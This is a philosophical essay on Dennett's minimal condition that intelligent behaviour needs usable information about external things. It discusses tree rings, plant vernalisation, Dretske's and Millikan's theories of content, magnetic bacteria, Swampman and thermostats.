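# Intentionality as usable information: must internal states be about external things for intelligent behaviour?

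## Information that is present and information that can be used

Cognitive scientists commonly explain intelligent behaviour by supposing that some of an animal's internal states are about things outside it. For example, a rat turns left at a junction in a maze because something in its brain carries information about where the food was last time. In *Things about Things* (2001), the American philosopher Daniel Dennett tried to state the least that such an explanation needs. He proposed that an embodied nervous system can produce intelligent activity only if it contains things that are about other things, in the minimal sense that information about those other things is present and the nervous system can use it to modulate behaviour.

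Dennett's contrast case is a tree. In a temperate climate a tree adds one layer of wood a year, usually a wide one in a good season and a narrow one in a drought. The trunk therefore carries information about the climate the tree has lived through, which a climatologist can read from a core sample. In Dennett's terms, the information is present but the tree has no way of using it.

Dennett drafted the chapter for a 1998 conference on cognitive science in Lisbon, according to Tufts University's *Publications* page for him. He begins with "Perhaps we can all agree" and offers the condition as common ground for people who disagree about nearly everything else. The condition is less clearly true than this modest phrasing suggests. One can doubt that intelligent behaviour always needs usable information. Even if it does, a state that carries such information may not represent anything, if representing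 something means standing for it and being able to do so wrongly. Both doubts depend on what the words of the condition mean.

### Information about something

Dennett distinguished two uses of "information" in Edge's *A Difference That Makes a Difference*, a conversation in which he looked back over fifty years of trying to fit them together. Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of communication, from the 1940s, measures how far a signal narrows down the possibilities, whatever the signal concerns. Semantic information is about particular things. The minimal condition concerns the semantic kind, since it mentions "other things" for the information to be about. But the growth-ring example suggests a modest reading of "present", on which information about the climate is present in the trunk as long as ring width and climate correlate well enough for an observer to infer one from the other.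 Shannon's measure can quantify how strong that correlation is, but not what it is useful for or to whom.

*Intentionality* (Dennett and Haugeland, 1987) defines its subject as aboutness, which a belief about icebergs has and an iceberg lacks. Medieval Scholastics coined the term from a Latin verb for pointing or aiming, and it has no special connection with intending to do something. The philosopher and psychologist Franz Brentano revived it in the nineteenth century. He held that all and only mental phenomena are about something, and concluded that minds could not be a kind of physical thing, because no physical phenomenon could have this feature. Many philosophers now reject that conclusion, but the oddities that make it tempting remain. A person can want a two-ton diamond that does not exist, but cannot sit on a chair that does not exist. A man can also hope that Jones will marry his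 sister without hoping that the Mad Strangler will, even if Jones is the Mad Strangler.

The minimal sense of "about" has neither oddity, at least if one reads it as correlation. Ring widths cannot correlate with a drought that never happened. And if a narrow ring carries information about the summer of 1816, it also carries information about the summer after the eruption of Tambora, since they are the same summer, whether or not anybody has made the connection. This sense is much weaker than Brentano's, but it obviously can apply to a physical system, and one can look for this kind of information in a brain without first settling what a belief is.

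### Predicting a system from outside

In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) approached aboutness through behaviour, asking how someone playing against a chess computer might predict its next move. She could use the laws of physics to trace the electrical states through its circuits, which is the physical stance. She could read the program and assume that the machine will run as designed, which is the design stance. Neither was practical against the best machines of the day, even for their designers. Her best hope was to work out the most rational move given the machine's goals and information. This is the intentional stance, Dennett's best-known idea, and an intentional system is anything whose behaviour we can at least sometimes explain and predict this way. Dennett did not claim that the computer really has beliefs, and the predictions are the same whether we call the states we ascribe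 to it beliefs or "Intentional whatnots".

We can take the intentional stance towards a machine without inspecting its insides, and the stance's success does not tell us what is in there. The minimal condition, by contrast, is a claim about the insides. An aside in the 1971 paper connects the two ideas. Dennett remarked there that the information we ascribe to the computer cannot merely be stored in it. He imagined an Arabian sheikh who owns the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* but knows no English. In some sense the sheikh possesses all the information in its volumes, roughly as the tree possesses the information in its rings. The chess computer must possess information about the board in a stronger sense, because it has to use that information to choose a move.

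### Growth rings and vernalisation

A plant can use information it carries about the past. Many strains of *Arabidopsis thaliana*, a small weed that is the standard plant in genetics laboratories, germinate in autumn and flower only after winter. Until then, a gene called FLC holds flowering back. In a process called vernalisation, weeks of cold shut FLC down, and a group of proteins keeps it off by putting chemical marks on the histones, the proteins around which the gene's DNA winds. The marks outlast the cold, and each cell passes them on to its daughter cells as the plant grows. In any one cell a copy of the gene is either on or off, but longer cold turns it off in a larger share of the cells, so the plant as a whole carries a graded trace of how long the cold lasted. Once the days lengthen, a plant with FLC silenced flowers, while a plant of the same strain that has had no winter goes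 on making leaves for much longer.

Like the rings, the silenced gene is a lasting physical trace of past weather, but the plant's later development depends on it in a way that can be tested. Some mutant plants silence FLC in the cold but fail to keep it silenced when warmth returns, and they flower late, much as a normal plant does after too short a winter.

A run of narrow rings may well affect how the tree grows afterwards, though, since the outer rings carry water and the whole trunk holds up the crown. If "usable" meant only "has some effect on what happens later", the information in the rings would qualify. Dennett's first book, *Content and Consciousness* (1969), gives a better criterion. He reserved the term "intelligent storage" for storing information that is for the system itself and not merely for its makers or users. For information to be for a system, the system must have some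 use for it, and hence must have needs. The resulting behaviour must be appropriate to those needs, given the conditions both when the information came in and when the system acts.

Flowering after a long cold spell passes the test, because a plant that flowers before winter risks losing its seed. The effect of a narrow ring on the flow of sap seems to be a mere by-product. If botanists found that trees adjust to drought by way of their narrow rings, and do better for it, then Dennett would have picked a bad example and the rings would count as usable after all. The distinction itself would survive. (What gives a state such a use in the first place, whether evolution, learning or a designer's purpose, is a question on which theories of content divide.)

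### Usable and used

Dennett's word is "usable", which is weaker than "used", because information can be available to a system before the system has occasion to act on it. Someone asleep still knows the way to the station. A vernalised plant in the short days of February may carry the trace of the cold for weeks before it flowers.

Showing that information is used takes different evidence from showing that it is usable. A system uses a piece of information if removing or altering that information changes what the system now does. One well-made intervention can show this, as the mutant plants do for FLC. Information is usable if it would change the system's behaviour in some situation the system can meet without being rebuilt. One positive case is enough to prove this too. Proving that information is *not* usable is far harder, because an experimenter who alters a state and sees no change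 may have tried the wrong situation. The claim that a tree cannot use its rings therefore rests on knowing a good deal about trees, not on a single experiment in which the rings had no effect.

The condition "without anyone's rebuilding it" is needed because enough engineering could make any trace usable. For example, one could fit a tree with a scanner that reads its rings and a pump that waters it accordingly. Learning is harder to classify. If the sheikh took English lessons, the encyclopaedia would then guide him very well. The lessons could count as a situation that he can meet as he is, or as a change in what he is, and I doubt that the concept of use settles which.

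Anyone who claims that a system can use a piece of information should say how much change in the system the claim allows.

### Usable by what?

Whether information is usable depends on the user, since a climatologist can use tree rings but the tree can't. A complicated system contains several possible users. Dennett's *Toward a Cognitive Theory of Consciousness* (1978) distinguishes computational, public and personal access to information. One part of a program has computational access to another when it can use the other's results in its own computations. Such access can be limited. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, had complained that the chess programs of the time reduced everything they found out about a line of play to a single number. The routine that decided which kinds of move to consider next could do little with that number, and it couldn't use the richer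 information held elsewhere in the program.

A programmer gets public access to a program's intermediate steps by adding a routine that prints them. Dennett stressed that this is a real addition to the program, because the printing routine needs its own computational access, and the information it can reach may differ from the information the program uses to control its behaviour. He compared the program to Henry Kissinger, Secretary of State under President Gerald Ford, and the printing routine to Ford's press secretary, Ron Nessen. Kissinger acted on a great deal that the public never heard, because Nessen, the public's only channel, had not heard it either.

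Personal access is a person's access to whatever he or she is conscious of. The nervous system uses much information to which the person has no such access. Some level of the visual system, for example, must have information about the movements of the eyes and the state of the inner ear, but the person does not. Dennett also cited a 1973 experiment by Lackner and Garrett, who played a different recording into each ear and told their subjects to attend to one of them. The sentences in the attended ear were ambiguous. In one of them, for example, a man "put out the lantern" as a signal to attack, which could mean either that he extinguished it or that he placed it outside. In the other ear, one group heard a sentence that settled the meaning ("He extinguished the lantern"). These subjects favoured the suggested meaning more than the control group did, so some part of each subject used the information,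 even though the subject could not report what the unattended voice had said.

The minimal condition refers to use by the nervous system, so computational access is the closest fit. The animal need not be aware of the information, and an outsider's ability to read it does not satisfy the condition. The climatologist, who has to drill into the tree to get the climate record, does not even have public access to it in Dennett's sense, because no faculty of the tree prints it out for her. A physiologist who records from a neuron with an electrode is in the same position, and the recording by itself shows only that the information is present.

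The case is harder when one part of an animal uses information that the rest of the animal cannot access. Dennett (1992), in *Verbal Language as a Communicative System*, borrowed a phrase from the philosopher Andy Clark and the psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith, who described knowledge that is "in the system" but not yet "to the system". A newly hatched cuckoo pushes the other eggs out of the nest for an evolutionary reason that we understand but, as Dennett said, the cuckoo does not. Rats change what they eat after being sick once, but only in response to a narrow class of cues, and they do not adapt this quickly in the rest of their lives. Dennett warned against drawing the line too sharply, because a pianist who has trained only her hands will probably still manage organ pedals better than a beginner. Usability seems to come in degrees, according to how many different things a system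 can do with the same information. The minimal condition does not require any particular degree, so the chick meets it by using information about where the eggs are, even if that information can only guide pushing them out.

### Necessary for intelligence, enough for representation

The condition is necessary for intelligent activity but not sufficient. If it were sufficient, *Arabidopsis* would count as intelligent, because the plant uses information about the winter even though it has no nervous system.

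How substantial the requirement is depends on what one means by intelligence. In the 1992 lecture Dennett defined it most generally as "the capacity to extract information from the world and put it to good use". Since we live in time, he added, this comes to mining the past for the sake of the future. The definition descends from the "intelligent storage" of 1969, which required behaviour to suit the system's needs. On this definition, the minimal condition follows almost automatically, and no experiment could count against it, because a thing that has no usable information cannot put information to good use. To leave the question open, we have to identify intelligent behaviour in some other way, for instance by how reliably a system reaches its goals as circumstances vary, before we look inside the system. It is then at least conceivable that we could find a counterexample, a creature or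 machine whose body and surroundings contribute so much to its success that nothing in it carries usable information about anything else.

The other question, whether usable information is enough for representation, already arises for the plant. Laboratories vernalise *Arabidopsis* by keeping it in a cold room for some weeks, and the plant then flowers as it would after a real winter. The silenced gene may wrongly represent that winter has passed, it may correctly register several weeks of cold, or it may represent nothing and merely release flowering. The minimal condition is compatible with all three, because it requires only that the information be present and that the system be able to use it.

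### The questions that Dennett set aside

Dennett knew that the agreement he hoped for would end once theorists tried to say what the "things about things" are. Some take them to be competences or dispositions that the brain somehow embodies, as a network of simple connected units does after training. Others take them to be actual representations, such as sentences in a language of thought, images, maps or other data structures. If they are symbols, theorists have to explain how they are "grounded", that is, what ties them to what they stand for. Another question is whether their aboutness is genuine or only "as if", like the aboutness an encyclopaedia gets from the people who write and read it.

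The first of these disputes was active in robotics at the time. Dennett (1995), in *Cog as a Thought Experiment*, recalled a workshop at which Maja Mataric showed a film of her robots moving through the laboratory together. "They're flocking," she said, "but that's not what they think they're doing." The film suggests that robots can flock without explicitly representing what they are doing. But a robot can hardly stay with a flock unless it responds in some way to where the others are, so the film doesn't show that robots can flock without usable information about their neighbours.

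Dennett thought these were the wrong questions to concentrate on for now, even if they ultimately make sense and deserve answers. In his view, interest in them had depended on two idealising assumptions, about how to capture content and how to isolate the vehicles of content from the "outside" world. Content is what a state conveys. A vehicle is whatever carries a content at a given place and time, such as ink on a page or a pattern of electricity in a wire. *Information-Theoretic Philosophy of Mind* (Winning and Bechtel, 2016) traces this sense of "vehicle" to Dennett's 1969 book.

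The plant in the cold room, which is not Dennett's example, suggests how an assumption about content could mislead us. Asking whether the state of its FLC genes means "winter is over" or "it has been cold for six weeks" assumes that some sentence captures exactly what the state conveys. A state that only allows flowering to go ahead may not have content that precise, in which case choosing between the two sentences only decides how we describe the state.

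Dennett's 1992 lecture gives an example about the vehicles. Someone looking for a key in thousands of shoe boxes ticks each box after searching it and makes it a rule never to open a ticked box. The rule is in her head, but the information about which boxes she has searched is on the boxes, so she doesn't have to remember it.

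## How a state comes to carry information for the system that has it

A stranger who did not know the searcher's rule could not use the ticks on the shoe boxes. The philosophers Fred Dretske, Ruth Millikan and Nicholas Shea have each tried to say in general what gives a state a use for the system that has it. They cannot appeal to a person who already understands what the state means, because they want to explain how anything comes to be about anything.

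Philosophers often test such theories on an example from Dretske. Some aquatic bacteria that cannot tolerate oxygen contain tiny magnetic crystals called magnetosomes. In the northern hemisphere, the earth's magnetic field slopes downwards as it runs north. The crystals line the bacterium up with the field, so it swims north and down, away from the oxygen-rich surface. But an experimenter with a bar magnet can lead it up into water where the oxygen kills it. The bacterium seems to have made a mistake, yet its crystals have lined up with the local magnetic field, as they always do. Their alignment was a misrepresentation if it was about where to find oxygen-poor water, but not if it was about the direction of local magnetic north.

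### Dretske's definition of carrying information

In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), Dretske set out to define information without mentioning anyone who interprets it. He thought that information was in the world before minds were, and that minds developed out of it. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, put the definition in one line. A signal *r* carries the information that *s* is *F* when

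P(*s* is *F*, given *r* and *k*) = 1, while P(*s* is *F*, given *k* alone) < 1.

The letter *k* stands for what the receiver already knows about the possibilities. If a chess player knows that her opponent's knight is on one of two squares, she can learn that it is on the second by being told that it is not on the first. For a receiver with no prior knowledge, such as a bacterium, *k* can be left out. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank if, given the reading, the tank is certain to contain some.

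The certainty must come from a lawful connection, not from luck. If Ann rings Bob whenever Carol rings Dave, but only by coincidence, the ringing of Dave's phone carries no information about Ann's call, because nothing connects the two calls. Likewise, a thermometer carries information about the room it hangs in, but none about another room that happens to be at the same temperature.

Dretske had several reasons for insisting on a probability of 1. If 0.9 were enough, a signal that made it 0.91 probable that a ball is red and 0.91 probable that it is large would carry both pieces of information, but it could fail to carry the information that the ball is both red and large. Information would also be lost as one signal copied another. If each of two links in a chain is right with probability 0.91, the whole chain may be right with a probability of only about 0.83. Finally, someone who draws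 a ball without looking from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones does not know that it is red, so Dretske saw no reason to say that she has that information.

Patrick Suppes, in *Probability and information*, thought the requirement of certainty was a mistake, though not fatal to Dretske's plan. It is demanding. Insects that strip a tree's leaves can cause a narrow ring in a wet year, so a narrow ring does not make a drought certain. Graded measures of correlation, such as mutual information, avoid this problem because they don't require certainty. Dretske kept the requirement but treated some background conditions as fixed. A voltmeter's pointer carries information about the voltage even though its spring might weaken one day, because we assume the spring is sound when we ask what the pointer indicates. He called these fixed assumptions "channel conditions", and admitted "a certain arbitrary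 or pragmatic element" in choosing them. So whether a narrow ring carries the information that there was a drought depends partly on whether we count insects as a possible cause.

On this definition information cannot be false, since a signal that makes it certain that *s* is *F* occurs only when *s* is *F*. Dretske accepted this, remarking that false information is no more a kind of information than a decoy duck is a kind of duck. In open water, the alignment of the bacterium's crystals carries information about the direction of magnetic north. It also carries information about the direction of oxygen-poor water, because a signal that guarantees one thing also guarantees whatever follows from it by law. When the experimenter brings her magnet close, the alignment stops carrying information about oxygen but still carries information about the local field. It has never carried false information.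 Since a representation can be wrong, representing must involve more than carrying information in this sense.

The 1981 theory did give a condition for when information, as opposed to the signal that carries it, has an effect. Suppose a friend has agreed to announce herself with three quick knocks, a pause and three more. Any knocks of that loudness would frighten a fly off the door, so the information that she has arrived does not cause the fly to move. That information does cause the person inside to believe that she has arrived, provided that the belief depends on the pattern of the knocks. Applying this condition means considering what would happen if one altered the feature of the signal that carries the information, which makes it close to the test for whether a system uses information.

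### How learning recruits an indicator

To make room for error, Dretske turned to functions. A heart has the function of pumping blood even when it fails to pump. Millikan, in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, stressed this difference between what a device is for and what it can do at the moment. If a state can have the function of indicating something, it can also fail to indicate it, and that failure looks like misrepresentation. Radu Bogdan, in *Information and Semantic Cognition*, made a similar distinction. Any physical trace of an interaction holds information *from* its source, but it holds information *about* the source only once it has a function.

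Dretske explained in *Explaining Behavior* (1988) how a state could acquire such a function through learning. For example, a blue jay eats its first monarch butterfly and vomits, because monarchs that fed on milkweed as caterpillars are poisonous. The next time it sees orange and black wings, it turns away. Some state of its visual system, C, presumably responded to such wings all along but had no special effect on what the bird ate. The bad meal changed the bird so that C now makes it turn away.

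Dretske distinguished two causes of this behaviour. The triggering cause, a monarch flying past and setting off C, explains why the jay turned away just now. The structuring cause, the earlier meal, explains why C makes the jay turn away rather than attack or do nothing. Similarly, a finger on a switch explains why a lamp came on at nine o'clock, and an electrician's work explains why that switch controls that lamp.

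What C indicated is part of the structuring cause. The meal gave C control over the bird's movements because C had been active when the bird was eating that kind of butterfly. If C had indicated the time of day, turning away whenever C occurred would have done the jay no good, and learning would not have wired it up that way. The information was present before the meal, and the bird came to use it because of what it was information about. An edible butterfly with the same markings will now set C off too. In that case C fails to indicate what learning recruited it to indicate, and the jay loses a meal. (William Ramsey has questioned whether a state in this position represents anything or merely passes on a cause.)

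One weakness comes from the strict definition of 1981. To be recruited for indicating monarchs, C must indicate them during learning. On the strict definition, this means C cannot occur without a monarch during that period, even though it can occur in response to something else soon afterwards. The philosopher Jerry Fodor doubted that real learning often meets this requirement, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*. Dretske could appeal to channel conditions again, but he would have to specify them without simply ruling out whatever causes errors.

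Evolution put the crystals in control of the bacterium's swimming because they led its ancestors to oxygen-poor water. But the crystals did this only by lining up with the magnetic field, so selection for one was also selection for the other. We can therefore say equally well that their function is to indicate oxygen-poor water or to indicate local magnetic north. Dretske had been looking for "nature's way of making a mistake", and in a 1986 paper he conceded that the bacterium did not clearly provide one.

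Giving the bacterium a second sense would not help. If it could also find its way by light, its inner state might have the function of indicating "magnetic north this way or less light this way". Dretske therefore required that the creature be able to keep learning new signs of the same thing, so that there is no fixed list of nearby stimuli the state could be indicating instead. Barry Loewer objected that learning stops at death, so every creature ends up with a fixed list. The requirement might also imply that any sense that works without learning has no content. In 1988 Dretske stopped requiring learning for content in general, but he still required it for content that explains behaviour. On that view, even if the bacterium's alignment is about something, that content does not explain why this bacterium swims as it does.

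The same question comes up for human vision, so accepting that bacteria do not represent anything would not settle it. Someone who looks at a chair across a room sees the chair, not the light coming from it or the pattern of activity in her retinas, even though her visual system responds to the chair only by responding to those.

### What the consumer needs

In *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984) and *Biosemantics* (1989), Millikan answered by looking at what happens when something acts on a state, instead of at what causes the state. She distinguished the producer of a representation from its consumer. David Papineau's *Teleosemantics* illustrates the distinction with vervet monkeys, which have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. Monkeys that hear these calls run into trees, look up or look down, respectively. The monkey that calls is the producer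 and the monkeys that respond are the consumers. One call is about leopards because the response to it, running into a tree, is right only if there is a leopard. In a single animal, the producer and the consumer can be two parts of the same nervous system.

On Millikan's account, we find out what a state is about by identifying the mechanism that consumes it and asking what that mechanism did in the past that helped such mechanisms survive and spread. The state's content is how states of its kind had to match the world for the mechanism to do this. The match need not have been reliable, so the account avoids the problem with probabilities of 1. For example, a beaver slaps the water with its tail at a hint of danger, and other beavers dive. The slap can mean danger even if most slaps are false alarms, as long as enough of them were true for diving to have helped beavers survive.

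In the bacterium, the consumer is its swimming machinery. This kept the bacterium's ancestors alive only when the crystals pulled them toward oxygen-poor water. Millikan therefore took the pull to represent oxygen-poor water, and near a bar magnet that representation is false. The pull's normal cause does not matter, so if a freak event spun a bacterium round and the pull happened to point to safety, the representation would be true.

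Dretske and Millikan disagreed about the bacterium partly because they wanted content to explain different things. Dretske wanted to know why a particular organism moves as it does, so he cared about what its states had indicated to it. Millikan wanted to know why behaviour of that kind succeeds when it does. Facts about the magnetic field explain why the bacterium survives only if we add that following the field leads to oxygen-poor water.

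### Tasks, and the relations that explain success at them

Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, combined elements of both approaches. He started from what he called task functions, which are usually outcomes that a system brings about robustly, over a range of inputs and circumstances, and that some process has stabilised. That process may be natural selection, learning from feedback, or the outcome's contribution to keeping the organism going.

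Representation requires two conditions beyond a task function, which the philosopher Frances Egan set out in a 2020 commentary on the book. An internal state must be related to the environment in a way the system can exploit to perform the task, and the algorithm by which the system processes the state must be crucial to performing it. The exploitable relation can be a correlation, as between a jay's visual state and a monarch, or a structural correspondence, as when the relations between the points on a map match the relations between the places. A state correlates with many things, and its content is the one that most directly explains how the system succeeds at its task.

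If the bacterium's task is to reach oxygen-poor water, Shea's rule seems to favour Millikan's answer. The correlation between the crystals' alignment and oxygen-poor water directly explains why swimming that way works, whereas the correlation with the magnetic field explains it only when combined with the fact that the field leads to such water. But the algorithm condition is harder to meet, because the crystals turn the whole cell passively, as the field turns a compass needle, which leaves little for an algorithm to do. Shea's conditions could therefore imply that the alignment is not a representation, even though it carries information that guides the bacterium.

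Egan argued that Shea's account contains a pragmatic element he had not recognised, meaning, roughly, that content depends partly on what the person giving the explanation wants to explain. She also argued that the contents the account assigns explain nothing. Shea has replied to both charges. The first is a worry because someone who describes the bacterium's task as "swimming along the magnetic field" gets a different content from someone who describes it as "reaching oxygen-poor water". Shea must answer by appealing to the history that stabilised the behaviour, and that history has to favour the second description.

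Real magnetic bacteria complicate the case further. According to *Anomalous Magnetic Orientations of Magnetosome Chains in a Magnetotactic Bacterium*, they generally look for the boundary between water with oxygen and water without it, rather than just fleeing oxygen, and the magnet turns a search in three dimensions into a search along one line. The Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution's *Magnetic Misfits* describes samples that researchers took from a pond on Cape Cod in the summers of 2003 to 2005. The samples contained high concentrations of bacteria that swim towards magnetic south when there is too much oxygen. The accepted model could not explain this behaviour, which should take them up at that latitude.

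If the bacterium's magnet supplies only a line, and oxygen sensing determines which way the bacterium swims along it, then the swimming machinery needs only that the line run across the layers of water, which is less than Millikan supposed. On her theory, the alignment would then be about the direction of that line, and it would be false if a bar magnet turned the bacterium sideways. So her method gives a definite answer only once biologists have worked out what the consumer, here the swimming machinery, does.

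### The frog's fly-detector

A frog shoots out its tongue at anything small, dark and moving. In a pond this usually gets it a fly, but it will snap at an inedible pellet just as readily. The visual state that triggers the tongue could be about flies, about food, or about small dark moving things. If it is about small dark moving things, a frog that swallows a pellet has perceived it correctly, even though it gets no food. If it is about food, the frog has misperceived the pellet.

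The frog's evolutionary history does not obviously settle which of these descriptions is right. In the ponds where frogs evolved, enough of the small dark moving things were edible that snapping at them helped frogs survive. The frogs that snapped at food were the ones that snapped at small dark moving things, so the same frogs would have survived whichever description we choose. According to PhilPapers' *Teleological accounts of mental content*, the main objection to theories that derive content from biological function is that the functions are indeterminate in this way and so cannot yield determinate contents.

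Millikan answers that the state is about frog food, because the tongue fed the frog's ancestors only when there was food where it landed. Critics have replied that other conditions were also necessary, such as gravity and oxygen, yet the frog's state is surely not about gravity. Millikan can exclude these because they are always present, and she counts only conditions that vary with the representation. Light reflected from the fly is harder to exclude, since it does vary with the representation and the frog could not have caught the fly without it. Another critic pointed out that an infected fly or a nearby crow would have cancelled the benefit of the meal, so on Millikan's theory the frog's state might have to mean "uninfected food with no crow nearby".

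Paul Pietroski raised a different objection in 1992 with imaginary creatures called the kimu. They are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that responds to red. These kimu enjoy the sight of red, and every morning they climb a hill to look at it. This keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. On Millikan's theory, the brain state means "no snorf this way" and is not about red. Yet a kimu that saw a red flag in a crowd of snorf would happily join them, and it might not recognise a snorf if it met one.

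Millikan accepted this consequence. She argued that a state need not represent its cause, since otherwise a tortoise, which cannot see that something is nutritious, could never think there was food ahead. But "red" fits the kimu's behaviour better than "no snorf" does. We can use "red" to predict where the kimu will go in circumstances its ancestors never met, whereas "no snorf" explains only why its ancestors did well by going there.

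Karen Neander and Peter Schulte made a similar point about scientific explanation. Theories of vision generally describe an animal as representing an object's visible features first, and properties it cannot see, such as nutritional value, later if at all. A scientist who studies how the frog's visual system picks out its target will therefore want a content like "small, dark and moving", while an ecologist who asks why frogs do not starve may prefer "food". Both may be right. In a discussion of the blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, Egan held that no existing informational or teleological theory picks out contents as fine-grained and determinate as we usually assume the contents of mental representations to be. Dennett had long argued that there may be no deeper fact in such cases. The frog's behaviour does not depend on the answer, because on any of these readings the frog has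 information about its surroundings and uses it to catch flies.

### Swampman

The theories that rest on function all make a state's content depend on a history of evolution or learning. In 1987 Donald Davidson described a case that makes this seem odd. Lightning strikes a swamp and, by coincidence, the matter there forms an exact physical copy of a man. The copy, Swampman, walks to the man's home, greets his friends and appears to know their names. But Swampman has no ancestors and has learned nothing. On these theories, he has no beliefs about the friends or anything else, though he behaves exactly as if he did.

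Defenders of these theories can argue that the verdict is less strange than it sounds. Lalor (1998), in *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, imagined a man having a heart attack and a duplicate who materialises at that instant, clutching his chest. Something is wrong with the man, because his heart is not doing what hearts evolved to do. The duplicate's organ never evolved to do anything, so nothing counts as its failing. If representations can be wrong only by failing to do what they are for, Swampman's states cannot be wrong either, so they are not representations. Millikan and Papineau also replied that their theories are empirical accounts of what content is and do not try to match everyone's use of the word, so intuitions about a case that never happens should not count for much.

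Lalor thought that Swampman could acquire content very quickly. Suppose a fly buzzes round his head as he comes into existence, and he starts to wave it away. He goes on waving only because the fly is there, and by then, Lalor argued, the states that control his hand are about the fly. If a miracle moved Swampman every instant to a different planet, each with its own insects that look like flies, he would never complete an act of perception and his states would be about nothing. On this view, content needs a causal connection with an environment, and evolution is only the usual way of getting one. Shea's theory also allows Swampman to acquire content, because learning and survival within one lifetime can give him task functions that he did not start with.

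In *Get Real*, Dennett (1994) did not think the question deserved an answer. He asked whether a cow's offspring would be a shark if it were atom for atom like one, and expected a biologist to treat this as a laboured joke. Physicists who found something that attracted iron without a magnet's internal structure would likewise, he thought, have more important things to worry about than whether to call it a magnet. This is a fair complaint about looking for essences, but it does not explain why history should matter to what a creature's states are about if creatures with different histories can do all the same things.

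The minimal condition applies differently to Swampman's apparent memories and his perceptions. At first, his "memory" of the way to the station matches the streets only by luck, so by Dretske's 1981 definition it carries no information about them, even though it will get him to the station. But his eyes respond to a passing fly as lawfully as anyone else's, and he can use what they pick up to follow it. He therefore has usable information about the fly as soon as he sees it, whether or not he represents it.

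### Dretske and Dennett on differences that make no difference

In the Edge conversation, Dennett cited a slogan he attributed to Donald MacKay and Gregory Bateson, that information is "a difference that makes a difference". Dretske's contribution to the 1994 exchange, *Differences That Make No Difference*, concerned conscious experience. Someone hunting for a thimble can look straight at it without noticing it. Dretske held that she still sees it, and that it makes a difference to her experience but not to her beliefs.

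Dennett replied that this kind of seeing was an illusion of theorists who took ordinary language too seriously. He compared it with a camera obscura, a dark room where light through a pinhole casts an image of the outside world on the opposite wall. If someone pulls a face in front of the pinhole, the face appears briefly on the wall, but the room does not see it. A recording camcorder comes a little closer to seeing because it keeps the information for later use, but it still does not do enough with it. Dennett thought that seeing something requires categorising or identifying it in some way, if only as a blob worth a second look.

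He supported this with two experiments that were new at the time. John Grimes told people to study photographs for a memory test and to press a button if they saw anything change. Using an eye-tracker, he changed a large feature of the picture while their eyes were jumping from one point to another. Most people did not press the button when two cowboys on a bench exchanged heads, and half missed a bright blue crater lake turning black. Rensink, O'Regan and Clark alternated two versions of a picture, with a brief black screen between them. In one picture, an aeroplane that filled most of the frame gained and lost an engine. People could watch twenty or fifty alternations before they noticed, and some had still not noticed after thirty seconds.

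Dennett concluded that the brain keeps almost no record of most of what reaches the eye. The experiments show that people often fail to compare one view with the next, but they could fail either because they never took in the engine or because they took it in each time and forgot it a moment later. Dretske could accept the second explanation and still say that the engine made a difference to experience while it was in view. Dennett anticipated that people might do better than chance if forced to guess whether a picture had changed, which would prove that some of the information survived. He thought this would not help Dretske, because scientists take the same sort of guessing to show *unconscious* vision in people with blindsight, who can respond to objects they say they cannot see.

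The two philosophers disagree about what counts as conscious. Information about the engine is on the viewer's retinas throughout. It is usable, since anyone who attends to the wing will spot the change, but most viewers don't use it to detect the change.

### Design worth getting

In *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), Dennett defined semantic information as "design worth getting". A design, in his sense, does not need a designer. The jay that learns from a bad meal to avoid monarchs has improved its own design, and what it learned was worth getting because its behaviour now suits its needs better. Over many generations, natural selection similarly improved the design of the magnetic bacterium by favouring ancestors whose crystals led them to the right water.

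This makes semantic information relative to whoever would benefit from it, as "intelligent storage" was in Dennett's first book. A growth ring carries information by Dretske's definition whether or not anybody wants it, but by Dennett's it offers semantic information only to someone like the climatologist, who can use it to improve her theories. Dennett can also explain why the experimenter's magnet gives the bacterium no useful information, because a bacterium that followed it would only do worse.

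The definition does not settle what the frog's state is about. The design that frogs acquired was worth having because it fed them, and it is the same design whether we say it detects food or small dark moving things. The definition also leaves open when a design has to be useful. A jay that avoids monarchs in a place where all of them are edible gains nothing there from the change in its behaviour, and may benefit only if it flies somewhere else. In the conversation with Edge, Dennett said he stood by the book's chapter on information but was already revising it.

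## Whether usable information is enough for representation

A simple thermostat contains a strip of two metals that expand by different amounts as they warm up, so the strip bends as the room's temperature changes. When the room gets cold enough, the strip closes a switch and the heating comes on. The bend carries information about the room's temperature, and the thermostat uses that information to control the heating. If having usable information about something were enough to represent it, the strip would represent the temperature.

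Dennett did not claim in *Things about things* that usable information is enough for representation. Anyone who does claim this has to explain whether a thermostat represents temperature. Dennett's 1969 test, that stored information must serve the system's own needs, would exclude the thermostat, because it serves the needs of the people in the house. The same test would include a vernalised plant, which uses a stored record of winter cold to time its own flowering.

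If we accept this result and say that plants have very simple representations, calling something a representation may explain very little. Ramsey (2007), in *Demands on a representational theory*, the opening chapter of his book *Representation Reconsidered*, asked readers to imagine a theory that explains some mental capacity without representations. It would presumably describe a mechanism whose inner states respond to particular inputs. But on one popular usage those states would represent those inputs, so the theory would be representational after all. Ramsey took this as a sign that something had gone badly wrong, since the claim that minds work by representing things is supposed to be an empirical claim that could be false.

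### Bennett's unity condition

Dennett allowed that we can take the intentional stance towards a thermostat and say that it closed the switch because it perceived that the room was below 65 degrees, wanted the room to be at 65, and thought that closing the switch would help. Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, tried to avoid extending the stance this far while keeping the rest of Dennett's view.

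Jonathan Bennett assumed that chemistry can in principle explain any movement an animal makes, and more precisely than talk of beliefs can. But he thought that explanations in terms of beliefs and wants can group together episodes that have nothing else in common, and so show patterns that a chemical explanation would not reveal. He considered this a better reason to talk of beliefs than our ignorance of the chemistry or the idea that we are free to describe things however we like. He wanted to require that we use such concepts only where they unify otherwise disparate episodes, and called this the unity condition.

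The thermostat does not qualify as having representations. Whenever its switch closes, it does so because the strip has cooled past a certain point. The description "the thermostat thought the room was cold" applies in the same cases and adds nothing to this explanation.

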